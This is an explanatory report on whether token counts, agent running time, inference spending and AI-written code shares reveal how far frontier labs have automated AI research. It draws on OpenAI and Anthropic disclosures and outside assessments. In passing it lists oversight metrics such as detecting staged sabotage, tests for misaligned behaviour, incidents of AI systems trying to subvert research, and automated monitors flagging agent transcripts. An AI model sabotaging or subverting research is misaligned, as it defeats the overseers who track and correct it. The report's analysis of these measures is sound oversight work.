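# Can compute and token usage data show how far AI labs have automated their own research?

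## What would it mean for AI research to be automated, and why might usage data show it?

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of developing and improving AI systems, from choosing ideas to running experiments and training models. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do most of this work at the frontier and are known in the field as labs. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that research staff at the leading labs now delegate core tasks to teams of AI systems, and that some delegate all their coding. An "intelligence explosion" is the extreme case, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones, and years of advances happen in months or less.

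Few people outside the labs can watch this work. But AI systems run on metered computers, so there are records of how much text they process, how long they run, how many processors they use and how much they cost. How much anyone can learn from those records depends on what AI research consists of and which parts of it use the most computing.

### What AI researchers do

For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work and sorted that work into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. In a typical piece of research, a researcher might suspect that a different mix of training data would make a model better at mathematics. She writes the code to change the mix, trains one small model with the change and one without it, watches both runs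 for crashes, compares the scores, and decides whether the difference is real. She then has to persuade colleagues to put the change into the next large model.

Much of that list is engineering. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop, separates the tasks of research engineers (writing and fixing code, monitoring experiments, collecting datasets) from those of research scientists (forming hypotheses, interpreting surprises, deciding which ideas get computing power). AI systems have so far helped most with the engineering. In 2024, all eight of Owen's interviewees expected automation over the following five years to centre on implementation, and they rated research direction and the analysis of results as harder to automate. They also said that high-level planning takes relatively little dedicated time but is crucial to whether a project is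 productive. This is a problem for measuring automation by volume, because the tasks that take the most time don't necessarily have the most effect on the outcome.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) provides a finer list, named after O\*NET, the database that economists use to break American jobs into tasks. It divides AI research into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and more than sixty tasks, each with a rating from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI works end to end with little or no human involvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the six phases to sort the text that the company's own AI systems produced for researchers. Code is the largest category in January, every category grows by August, and high-level planning remains a minimal fraction throughout. The small share for planning probably means that people still set the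 direction, as OpenAI says they do, but it would be weak evidence on its own. A decision to drop one line of research for another can fit in a paragraph, so planning might stay a small fraction of the text even if AI did all of it.

### Tokens, training, inference and agents

Labs measure the text that a language model reads and writes in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Developers train a model by running large amounts of text and practice problems through it and adjusting its internal numbers until the output improves. The largest training runs can take three months or more. Running the trained model to produce output is called inference. Labs sell inference to customers and also use it for their own work. Automated research should show up in this second use, called internal inference.

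The boundary is less clear than the definitions suggest. In reinforcement learning, now a standard part of training, a model generates its own attempts at a problem and learns from whether they succeed. A lab can therefore generate huge numbers of tokens during training without replacing any of its researchers' work.

Most of the tokens that do replace such hours come from coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps, with or without a person watching. One instruction can start hours of work, and an agent can launch other agents to share it. Token use inside a lab can therefore rise steeply while the number of people giving instructions stays the same.

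### Three quantities that need not move together

"Automation" in this debate can mean at least three things. The extent of automation is how much AI R&D is done by AI systems rather than people. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI help multiplies the value of a researcher's labour, with compute (computing power) held fixed. Acceleration is how much faster AI capabilities improve than they did in a stated earlier period, whatever the cause.

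Suppose a lab has enough compute for 20 sizeable experiments a week, and one experiment in ten yields an improvement worth keeping. In January the staff use agents a little, prepare 18 experiments a week and find 1.8 improvements on average. By June token use has risen tenfold and agents write nearly all the experiment code. The same staff now prepare 60 experiments a week, which would have taken more than three times as many people in January. But the lab still has compute for only 20, so the average number of improvements rises from 1.8 to 2 a week, a gain of 11%.

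A sensible lab would use the surplus to run only the 20 most promising experiments, so progress would rise by more than 11%. The size of the gain would depend on how well people or agents can identify the most promising experiments, which token counts don't measure.

Economists also separate researcher uplift from research speed-up in their models. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a rule of thumb in which the pace of AI R&D grows with researcher uplift raised to the power 0.55 and with compute raised to the power 0.45. If compute is unchanged, doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5, because 3.5 to the power 0.55 is close to 2. The exponents are guesses, but the speed-up will be smaller than the uplift under any rule that gives some of the weight to compute.

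Acceleration can also come from buying more chips, without any automation. Anthropic's safety policy accounts for this. Its threshold for dramatic acceleration, as summarised in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), requires that progress run at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and that the cause plausibly be AI rather than growth in compute or other inputs. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic from the inside in autumn 2026, estimated that the pace on well-defined tasks was roughly twice the earlier one, and tentatively credited AI help with about 80% of the current acceleration. To make these estimates, METR needed records of model performance, training compute and staffing, as well as surveys and interviews.

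### From compute to better models

Anyone who reads progress off usage data relies on a chain. Compute produces tokens, tokens complete tasks, completed tasks yield research results, and results make better models. One can write it as a product:

progress = compute × (tokens per unit of compute) × (tasks per token) × (results per task) × (improvement per result)

Usage data measure the first term or the first two. Ten times the tokens would mean ten times the progress if the other rates held steady, but no more progress than before if agents needed twice as many tokens for each task and each task were worth a fifth as much to the research.

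The number of tokens produced per unit of compute depends on the model and the software. A small model produces more tokens per processor than a large one, and better software can reduce the compute a given job needs, so a lab's measured compute for internal inference could fall while its agents did more work. Spending also depends on prices. Daily spending on agents per OpenAI researcher rose steeply from late July 2026, and the software developer Willison (2026) guessed that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, part of the rise may reflect a change in the price per token.

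Using more tokens does not reliably mean finishing more tasks, or finishing them better. Agents retry, take detours and sometimes fail after hours of running. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on research taste, the ability to choose experiments worth running. It found only a slight average gain from a set-up that had Anthropic's Opus 5.0 think at greater length. Agents also do not always finish tasks alone. At OpenAI, over half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

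The largest estimates in the debate also depend on this link. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that a single frontier developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI systems reach expert level at R&D with running costs like today's. This assumes that an agent's tokens would produce an expert's day of work, which today they often do not.

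Other tasks hardly matter, even though agents complete them well. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of every dependency in a project and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check. People ask for such things because they now take little effort, and he suggests that the code involved might be worth 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. Even when agents do useful tasks, the work they cannot do limits how much research speeds up. Toner and colleagues apply Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, to this limit. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. If agents do half the work at ten times the speed, research goes 1.8 times as fast, and even if they did that half instantly, it would go only twice as fast.

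Finally, results have to carry over to a real model. A trick that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and testing it at scale takes compute that other experiments also need. The change must then wait for a training run. Easy discoveries also run out, so each further gain tends to take more research than the last. OpenAI describes its research as a loop that a failure at any step can delay, and it expects that the pace of progress "likely won't keep pace with these specific metrics".

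Usage data are still useful because agents must run inference to do research. A lab with very little internal inference could not have handed most of its research to agents, even if its executives said it had. High usage is harder to interpret, because it could come from a lab that has automated nearly everything or from one whose staff use models heavily for minor tasks such as making diagrams.

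### Why tests of the models are not enough

The obvious alternative is to test what AI systems can do. Researchers have built many benchmarks, standard sets of scored tasks, for the skills that AI research needs. Chan, Padarath and colleagues find these insufficient in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a March 2026 paper from the research organisation GovAI. Most benchmarks test software engineering, and few test choosing which ideas to pursue. Real research has vaguer goals, longer horizons and more coordination than a test can reproduce, so a rising score shows progress towards automation but not how much remains. Test questions leak into training data, and models quickly reach the top of a scale, after which it can't measure further improvement. Benchmarks on which an agent works alone are also a poor guide to how people and agents perform together, as they do in the labs.

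The deeper objection to benchmarks is that they measure what AI could do rather than what labs actually have it do. The GovAI paper proposes fourteen metrics, in four groups, to track this use and its effects on the pace of progress and on oversight. Oversight here means people's understanding of the research and their informed control over it.

| Group | Where the data come from | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
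| Experimental | Tests on AI systems | Scores on AI R&D tasks; comparisons of AI, humans and mixed teams; detection of staged sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance |
| Survey-based | Answers from staff | Reported use and productivity gains; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Operational | Records of ongoing work | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-produced work; incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert research |
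| Organisational | Budgets, staffing and rules | Headcount and spread of performance; division of compute among uses; share of R&D spending that goes to compute; lists of what AI may do without approval |

None of the fourteen metrics is a plain count of tokens. Internal inference appears only as one part of the division of compute, and the paper recommends comparing it with the inference a lab sells, since a company that is simply growing will use more of both. The paper's general method is to use one metric to help rule out explanations other than automation for a change in another. Headcount, for instance, might fall because agents have replaced researchers or because funding has dried up, and it might rise during rapid automation because people who do what agents cannot become more valuable. But if internal inference grew faster than inference sales while researchers' hours shifted from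 writing code to checking what agents wrote, the combination would be hard to explain without automation. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) similarly proposes that labs report how their spending on inference for AI R&D compares with what they pay human researchers, along with benchmark results and staff surveys.

Combining metrics has limits. Chan, Padarath and colleagues acknowledge that many of their metrics record automation after it has happened. They also describe a case in which AI does almost everything, but one remaining human task slows the whole process, so the metrics show high automation with little acceleration. When AI takes over that task, progress could speed up dramatically while the metrics barely change.

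### Who holds the data

The labs hold nearly all of the relevant data, including token logs, agents' running times, records of each computing job's purpose, payroll and experimental results. A cloud company that rents processors to a lab knows how many it supplied and what it charged, but the bill does not show whether a processor was training a model, answering customers or running a research agent. Investors see accounts and share-offering documents, which occasionally contain more direct evidence. According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the American public, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

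Regulators have limited information. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover internal use of AI for research or don't specify which indicators a lab must report. Outside estimators such as Epoch AI work from public sources, and GovAI researchers suggest that they start with headcount and the division of compute, where public sources cover these. A few outsiders get more access by agreement with a lab, on the lab's terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative.

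## What do token counts and agent running time inside a lab show?

Much of what the public knows about the volume of agent work inside a lab comes from OpenAI, which published figures on its own staff in June, September and November 2026. The figures are in tokens, dollars and hours of running time. All three rose quickly during the year, though at different rates, and any of them can rise without much more research getting done.

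### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (25 June 2026) describes how the company's employees use its coding agent, Codex. Among active users in the research department, the median person's output tokens (those the model writes) were 56 times as high in June 2026 as in November 2025. Over the same months, the median rose 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in the legal department.

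A low starting point explains some of this growth. It took until December 2025 for the average OpenAI engineer to shift most of their use of the company's products to Codex, and the median researcher still used coding agents modestly at the start of 2026. A chatbot usually writes a few hundred words and stops, while an agent can keep writing for hours, so anyone who switches from chatbots to agents will use far more tokens, even if they hand over only a little more of their work. By June, Codex accounted for 99.8% of output tokens generated inside OpenAI, so switching can explain very little of the growth since then.

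OpenAI wrote in its September report, *Research acceleration*, that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, and its researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. These figures are based on API prices, which are what an outside customer would pay for the same tokens. OpenAI's own cost could be much lower, because it pays for processors and electricity rather than the API price.

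Even customers do not all pay the list price. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reports that OpenAI lets ordinary users of OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, run agents through Codex on a $23 monthly subscription. Value at API prices is best read as a token count weighted by each model's price.

The two dollar figures also show how unevenly researchers use agents. If a tenth of researchers use at least $7,000 a day and another 40% use at least $600, the average is at least $940, well above the $600 median. The investor Tunguz estimates that a top researcher uses $2.5 million a year.

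OpenAI reported agent running time as a ratio to human labour. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, a figure that Fortune (2026) and other outlets highlighted. Before June the ratio had been below one.

OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, on 18 November 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, takes a new ratio of 5.7 agent-workdays from it and dates the ratio to November. By then, the heaviest users had reached as much as $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). That figure may describe users above the 90th percentile, so comparing it with August's $7,000 would not give a reliable growth rate.

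### How OpenAI counts an agent-workday

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time by one agent. The ratio is the total running time of all agents divided by the time people worked. Suppose a researcher launches an agent that runs for three hours and starts four subagents, each of which works on part of the job for two hours. In the three hours the researcher works, the five agents run for a total of 11 hours, or about 1.4 agent-workdays.

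OpenAI states that its counts of simultaneous agents include subagents. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports, second-hand, that the 3.1 ratio includes them too. The article converts that ratio into 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, about what one agent would accumulate by running day and night. A ratio of 5.7 gives 45.6 agent-hours, or nearly two agents running around the clock for each person.

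These ratios don't mean that researchers produce 3.1 or 5.7 times as much, because the amount of work done in an agent-hour varies. If one agent fixes a bug in 20 minutes and another takes four hours to fix the same bug, the slower one adds twelve times as much to the total. A better model could therefore lower the ratio while getting more done. Researchers may also have five agents try different approaches at once to get a result sooner, and the total includes the time of all five even if only the best result is kept.

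Recorded running time also depends on whether the log includes time that agents spend waiting. Anthropic reports, in a passage that Pistillo and colleagues quote, that sessions with its Claude models are idle around 80% of the time, waiting for a person to respond. At that rate, a lab that logged whole sessions would record about five times as much running time as one that logged only working time. OpenAI's June post used a narrower measure, hours of "agent turns", to report that the top 1% of daily users ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day. The September report refers only to "agent runtime".

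Tunguz compares the ratio to a factory's extra shifts. He writes that where the market sees tripled productivity, a finance chief would see a company paying for a second and third shift. The comparison fits the hours worked, but factory managers know roughly what a night shift produces, and nobody has published an equivalent figure for agents' output. Friar (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, repeated the 3.1 figure in *The Work Now Within Reach*, a post about the company's business, but said only that agents give people "more capacity to pursue promising ideas".

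### How fast use is growing

If a quantity grows steadily by a factor *g* over *t* months, it doubles every *t* × ln 2 / ln *g* months. The median researcher's tokens grew by a factor of 56 in 7 months, which gives a doubling time of 1.2 months. The same formula gives quite different doubling times for other measures of the same lab.

| Measure | Period | Change | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
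| Output tokens, median active user in research | November 2025 to June 2026 | 56-fold | 1.2 months |
| Value at API prices, median researcher | April to late August 2026 | about $50 to $600 a day | about 1.3 months |
| Agent-workdays per human workday | End of May to mid-August 2026 | below 1 to 3.1 | 1.5 months or less |
| Agent-workdays per human workday | Mid-August to autumn 2026 | 3.1 to 5.7 | about 3 months |

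The bottom row depends on when OpenAI measured the 5.7. The doubling time is 3.4 months if that figure describes mid-November, or 2.8 months if it was about three weeks old when published, as the September figures were. Either way, running time grew more slowly in the autumn than in the summer, when it more than tripled in two and a half months.

In an entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* dated 5 October 2026, Yafah Edelman and Luke Emberson estimate that OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use, valued at API prices, has recently doubled roughly every month, faster than any row in the table. Steady doubling appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. They used breakpoint fits, which join two or more such lines and find the dates where a change of slope best matches the data. The slope of the latest line gives the recent doubling time, so slower growth in earlier months doesn't lengthen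 the estimate.

The method suits a series that has changed pace, but it can make a single jump look like sustained fast growth. In the chart Willison describes, median daily spending reached about $150 in June, stayed between $150 and $165 into July, and then climbed to roughly $600 by late August, doubling about every two weeks over the last month or so. If the cause was a new model reaching the staff, as Willison guesses, spending could have leveled off once everyone had switched. Monthly doubling would then describe the switch and be a poor guide to the following year. The rise in running time to 5.7 shows that use kept growing after August, but much more slowly.

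There are other reasons for the measures to disagree. Spending can be written as a product:

value at API prices = running hours × tokens per hour × price per token

A faster model writes more tokens in an hour, and a larger one usually costs more per token. Switching to either raises spending even if agents run for the same number of hours. Spending also covers the text that agents read, which a count of output tokens leaves out.

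The token and dollar figures in the table are medians, so they reflect use by the person in the middle of the ranking. Running time is a total, and a small number of people with dozens of agents can account for much of it. When ordinary staff take up a tool that enthusiasts already use heavily, the median can rise much faster than the total. The running-time ratio divides agent hours by human labour, so hiring lowers it. If OpenAI's research staff had grown by 10% between August and the autumn, the 84% rise in the ratio, from 3.1 to 5.7, would mean that total agent hours had doubled.

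Outside observers can learn little about automation from a doubling time without knowing its unit, its dates and the group it describes. Extrapolating the August spending figures would suggest that use grows about 4,000-fold in a year, while extrapolating the autumn running-time figures would suggest growth of between 11-fold and 20-fold.

### What the agents were working on

OpenAI sorted agent tokens by research phase. Code was the largest category in January. By August, two other categories, technical help and monitoring runs, had grown notably, while planning stayed minimal.

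A task can use a large share of a lab's tokens while replacing little human working time. An agent that watches a training run overnight may write a short note every few minutes, whether or not anything happens. A person doing the same job might check the run twice before bed and be woken by an alarm if it crashed. The agent produces many more tokens than the person would have written words, but the work it replaces may amount to half an hour.

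OpenAI does offer evidence that the technical help replaced human work. Several teams held office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Daily posts also fell in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the traffic. These observations are more informative than the token counts because they show researchers asking other people for help less often. They concern troubleshooting, though, not the choice of what to research. Part of the drop could also come from researchers solving more problems without any help, but it would be a strange coincidence if that happened in the same months.

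### How often the agents succeed

Tokens accumulate whether or not an agent finishes its task, so OpenAI also tried to measure success. It used an AI classifier on researchers' sessions with agents to estimate how long each task would have taken a person and to classify whether the agent had succeeded. From January to July, success rates generally rose across several ranges of task length. People still had to help with the longer tasks, including more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

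That last figure covers only successful tasks, so agents finish an even smaller share of all tasks alone. If agents succeeded at 70% of such tasks, for example, they would have finished fewer than 35% without help. The November report gave this share directly for shorter tasks. Agents finished 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and Udinmwen specifies that they did so without human help.

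Agents' success varies widely by kind of work, which the averages don't show. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs trained models. So agents do well at monitoring, one of the activities whose token use grew notably between January and August, but poorly at some core engineering. A failed attempt can easily use more tokens than a successful one because the agent keeps retrying. If a lab's researchers began giving agents harder engineering problems, token use might therefore jump well before the agents solved many of them.

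The success rates call for some caution, partly because OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. These may well be the open-ended tasks, where even a person would struggle to say whether the work had succeeded. The task lengths are also a model's estimates, and OpenAI's June post describes similar estimates as directional, not exact. Researchers are unlikely to give an agent a task they expect it to fail, so 46% is probably higher than the success rate would be across all two-to-four-hour research tasks. As researchers come to trust agents with harder work, the measured rate could fall even while agents take over more of the research.

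These results bear on a milestone that OpenAI announced in the September report. In autumn 2025 the company set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and it now says its measurements show it has met that goal. OpenAI defines an intern as a system that works under human direction and can do clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take a skilled researcher days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

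The definition of the intern sets no success rate and allows supervision, so a system that finishes some tasks of several days while a person corrects it would meet it. OpenAI could therefore have reached the milestone in September and still have had agents that finished fewer than half of much shorter tasks alone in November. The milestone gives a rough idea of the hardest work that agents can sometimes do. Neither the milestone nor the figure of 3.1 shows how much of OpenAI's research they do.

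### Whom and what the figures cover

In the September report, OpenAI counts any member of its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure, manage projects or otherwise support the work. The median researcher by agent use may therefore be an infrastructure engineer or a project manager. Finding out whether AI has changed the work of the scientists who choose and interpret experiments would require separate figures for them.

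OpenAI also says that its measures of coding-agent use cover most but not all of it, because the tools change quickly. The totals for any single date are therefore too low, but the trend could overstate or understate growth. For example, if OpenAI's tracking caught 80% of agent use in August and 95% in November, the recorded total would rise by 19% with no change in actual use.

A single large project can also distort the totals. Pistillo and colleagues describe how OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to produce a machine-verified solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents ran for 88 hours and generated 130 billion tokens. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or 110,000 agent-workdays, at around 148,000 tokens an hour for each agent. A hypothetical research organisation of 2,000 people running agents at the August ratio would take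 almost 18 working days to use that much agent time. OpenAI announced the solution in September, between the dates of its two ratios. If OpenAI counts projects like this one as research use, a few of them could raise the ratio noticeably, even though proving theorems about fluids is not AI R&D.

### What other labs publish

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents three measures, none of which is a token count: how much of the company's AI R&D is done by AI, how well people and systems oversee its agents, and how it divides its compute. It also reports that, as of August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time, a figure that Pistillo and colleagues quote.

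How this figure compares with OpenAI's ratio depends almost entirely on the definition of a running agent and on the lab's headcount, which the figure doesn't include. If 30,000 agents run day and night, they accumulate 90,000 agent-workdays every day. For a hypothetical research and engineering staff of 3,000, that would be 30 per person, more than five times OpenAI's November ratio. But if the 30,000 includes sessions waiting for a person, and the agents are idle 80% of the time, the ratio falls to 6, almost the same as OpenAI's.

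Anthropic's safety monitoring also gives a rough measure of the volume of agent activity. The company says its automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, or one to two in every thousand. Pistillo and colleagues infer that agents on the platform generate 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. If those transcripts come from roughly the same 30,000 agents, the average one covers three to six minutes of running time. Most would then record brief jobs, perhaps by subagents, and very few would resemble a researcher's day of work.

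Pistillo and colleagues complain that labs disclose such information voluntarily and sporadically, each using its own metrics. Their figures for the volume of internal agent work come only from OpenAI and Anthropic, though Google may have published some elsewhere. Without shared definitions of these metrics, outsiders can track one lab over time but can't tell which lab has automated more.

Pistillo and colleagues doubt that a shared definition would help for long. They argue that agents work so fast and use so many tokens that any ratio of AI activity to human activity will look inflated from now on. This is a good objection to reading much into the ratio's level, but a less convincing one to tracking its changes, since a sudden jump from 5.7 to 50 would be worth investigating even if nobody knew exactly what either number meant. Pistillo and colleagues propose that labs report how independently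 agents carry out each kind of research task, which decisions remain with people, and how much compute agents can assign to experiments without a person's approval.

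## What do the shares of code and research work done by AI show?

Counting what agents produce avoids some of the problems of counting tokens or running time, because code that a lab adds to its systems has at least passed some check. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on code, experiments and who does each kind of research task. These figures come closer than token counts to measuring how much research is automated, but they don't measure how much faster research goes.

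### How much of the code AI writes

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code.

Some reports give a figure of 90%, such as The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. This figure covers a broader range of code than the 80%, so it is not a later reading of the same measure. The 80% is the share of code merged to production, the code that Anthropic's working systems run on, that the company can trace to Claude. The 90% is an estimate by Anthropic's leaders that also includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80% conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and because other software automatically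 generated some of the remaining lines.

The broader count is arguably more relevant to research, since researchers write a lot of throwaway code to run experiments. But unlike the narrower count, it is based on executives' estimates rather than records.

Google's best-known figures are older and use a different definition. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. In April 2025 he said the share was well over 30% and described it as code for which people had accepted AI suggestions. Engineers who accept suggestions line by line still do much of the programming, but they can produce the same share of AI code as engineers who give an agent a goal and leave it to write the whole change.

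Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The essay's introduction gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025 instead. The two versions can't both be exact, because output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and rose during 2025. If output in 2025 averaged twice the earlier level, the five-year average would be 1.2 times the 2024 level, and an eightfold rise over 2024 would be a 6.7-fold rise over that average. The 2024 baseline is better because it predates coding agents.

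OpenAI says its researchers are contributing code faster too, but it puts little weight on this in its September report. It describes data on the amount of code as easy to gather but hard to interpret, because nobody knows how closely that amount tracks research progress.

### Why cheap code inflates the figures

Anthropic's share and volume figures are more informative together. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines of code a day in 2024, nearly all of them written by people, and now merges eight times as many. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of those 800 lines, people would still have written the other 160, which is more than the engineer's entire daily output in 2024. Claude would then have added a great deal of code without replacing any that people used to write.

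The true number of human-written lines is probably much lower than 160, given the gaps in Anthropic's tracking and the automatically generated code. One employee quoted in the essay had written no code for about five months. Estimating how much code engineers still write requires the volume figure and some knowledge of the tracking, because the share would be 80% whether they were writing more code themselves than before or almost none.

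The share also becomes less informative as it nears 100%. AI writes four lines for every line from another source at 80%, nine at 90%, 49 at 98% and 99 at 99%. The ratio therefore roughly doubles between 98% and 99%, while the share rises by only one point. A lab at 99% could still hand over debugging, experiment design and even the choice of projects to AI, but the share could barely rise.

Volume has no such ceiling, but it grows for reasons that have little to do with research. People write more of anything that takes less effort to write. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but nobody would have spent four years on them, so counting them as four years of saved labour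 would exaggerate what Anthropic gained. They also helped customers more than they helped AI research.

The same thing is happening outside the labs. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, recorded about a billion commits (saved changes to code) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, a rate of roughly 14 billion a year, but few people would argue that programmers now achieve 14 times as much.

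A discussion of Kwa's analysis of the Anthropic figure suggests a way to interpret an eightfold rise in output. Suppose an engineer spends half her time writing code and half on surrounding work such as deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If each line still needs as much surrounding work as before, she can at most double her output, even if writing the code takes no time. An eightfold rise must therefore mean that the surrounding work per line has also shrunk. Agents may have taken over some of it, which would be further automation. Engineers may also be giving each line less thought because they can replace it so easily, in which case the average line is worth less.

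Both are probably happening at Anthropic. Claude now reviews every proposed code change before it is merged, and in a retrospective analysis Anthropic found that a review like this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. But human review has become a new bottleneck, so people still do some of the surrounding work. Staff disagree about quality, but many think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

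Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It points out that it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, which removes one motive for padding, though code can become easy to produce and plentiful without that motive. If all the additional code were worth 5% to 20% as much as the original, the range Kwa suggests for low-value work, eight times the code would be worth only 1.35 to 2.4 times as much.

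### What Claude does beyond writing code

Most of the work people still do in AI research involves judgement, which counts of code don't measure. The June essay includes several other measurements that come closer to measuring it.

One measure is the share of Claude Code sessions that succeed, meaning the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the obscure setting responsible in about two hours. An engineer would normally have needed two or three days. However, staff chose which tasks to give Claude, and Claude also judged whether the sessions had succeeded.

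Anthropic also had a team of agents work on the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of zero means the strong model does only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% means it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents didn't have to decide whether the score was worth pursuing. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

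For the most direct test of judgement, Anthropic selected 129 moments from real research sessions between January and March 2026 when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It gave various Claude models the work up to that point and had them suggest a next step. Another Claude, given the session's outcome, then compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

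The 64% doesn't show that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff, because the researchers' choices in that test were already known to be mistakes. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If one decision in ten were a mistake of this kind and the rest resembled the second set, a model that won 64% of the first group and 20% of the second would have the better idea about 24% of the time. The trend across successive models is still interesting, because they were all tested on the same hard cases.

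### How Anthropic's automation index works

Success rates on selected tasks don't show how much of the whole job AI does. Anthropic tried to measure that with its R&D Automation Index, published on 17 September 2026. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company wants to detect a shift from AI collaborating with people to AI leading, including on decisions such as the direction of research.

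The fullest description of the method is in IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. It gives these steps:

1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026.
2. It grouped them into a tree of 542 categories, from broad to narrow, of which 378 are at the finest level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much of it AI does.
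4. A separate Claude model, acting as judge, gave each one an automation level.

The levels, AL0 to AL5, come from Epoch AI's scale. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the release, gives the results for August.

| Level | Who does the work | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D |
|---|---|---|
| AL5, fully autonomous | AI, with no human involvement | 0% |
| AL4, "AI leads" | AI does most of the task from a high-level prompt, and a person supervises | 26% |
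| AL3, "AI collaborates" | AI and people work on the task together | Over 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | People, with no AI or with lighter assistance | Under 10% |

The third row follows from Anthropic's statement that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. In February, AI led less than 1% of the work.

Anthropic's August count of 30,000 agents covered only its most heavily used internal platform, according to Park, so the company's total may be higher. The agent count can easily be a poor guide to the index. For example, ten thousand agents could all be testing variations of one idea, which would make up a small part of the index if humans still did the rest of the lab's tasks.

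### How far to trust the 26%

The meaning of the 26% depends on how tasks are weighted. If all 378 of the narrowest categories counted equally, AI would lead about 98 of them. If frequent tasks counted for more, a few routine jobs such as checking training runs could account for most of the 26%. Weighting tasks by the hours people would otherwise spend on them would come closest to measuring saved labour, but high-level planning would barely count if tasks were weighted by either time or frequency.

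The sample has its own bias because it comes from written records. Agents log nearly everything they do in full, while two researchers who decide over lunch to abandon a project may leave a single Slack message or nothing. Human decisions are therefore likely to be underrepresented in the sample, which would raise the index.

The date of the task sample can affect the measured trend. A list of tasks from July includes work that people began doing only because agents had made it easy, and it omits work from February that had since disappeared. If Anthropic applied the July list to February, some of the increase could be due to the list matching February's work less well.

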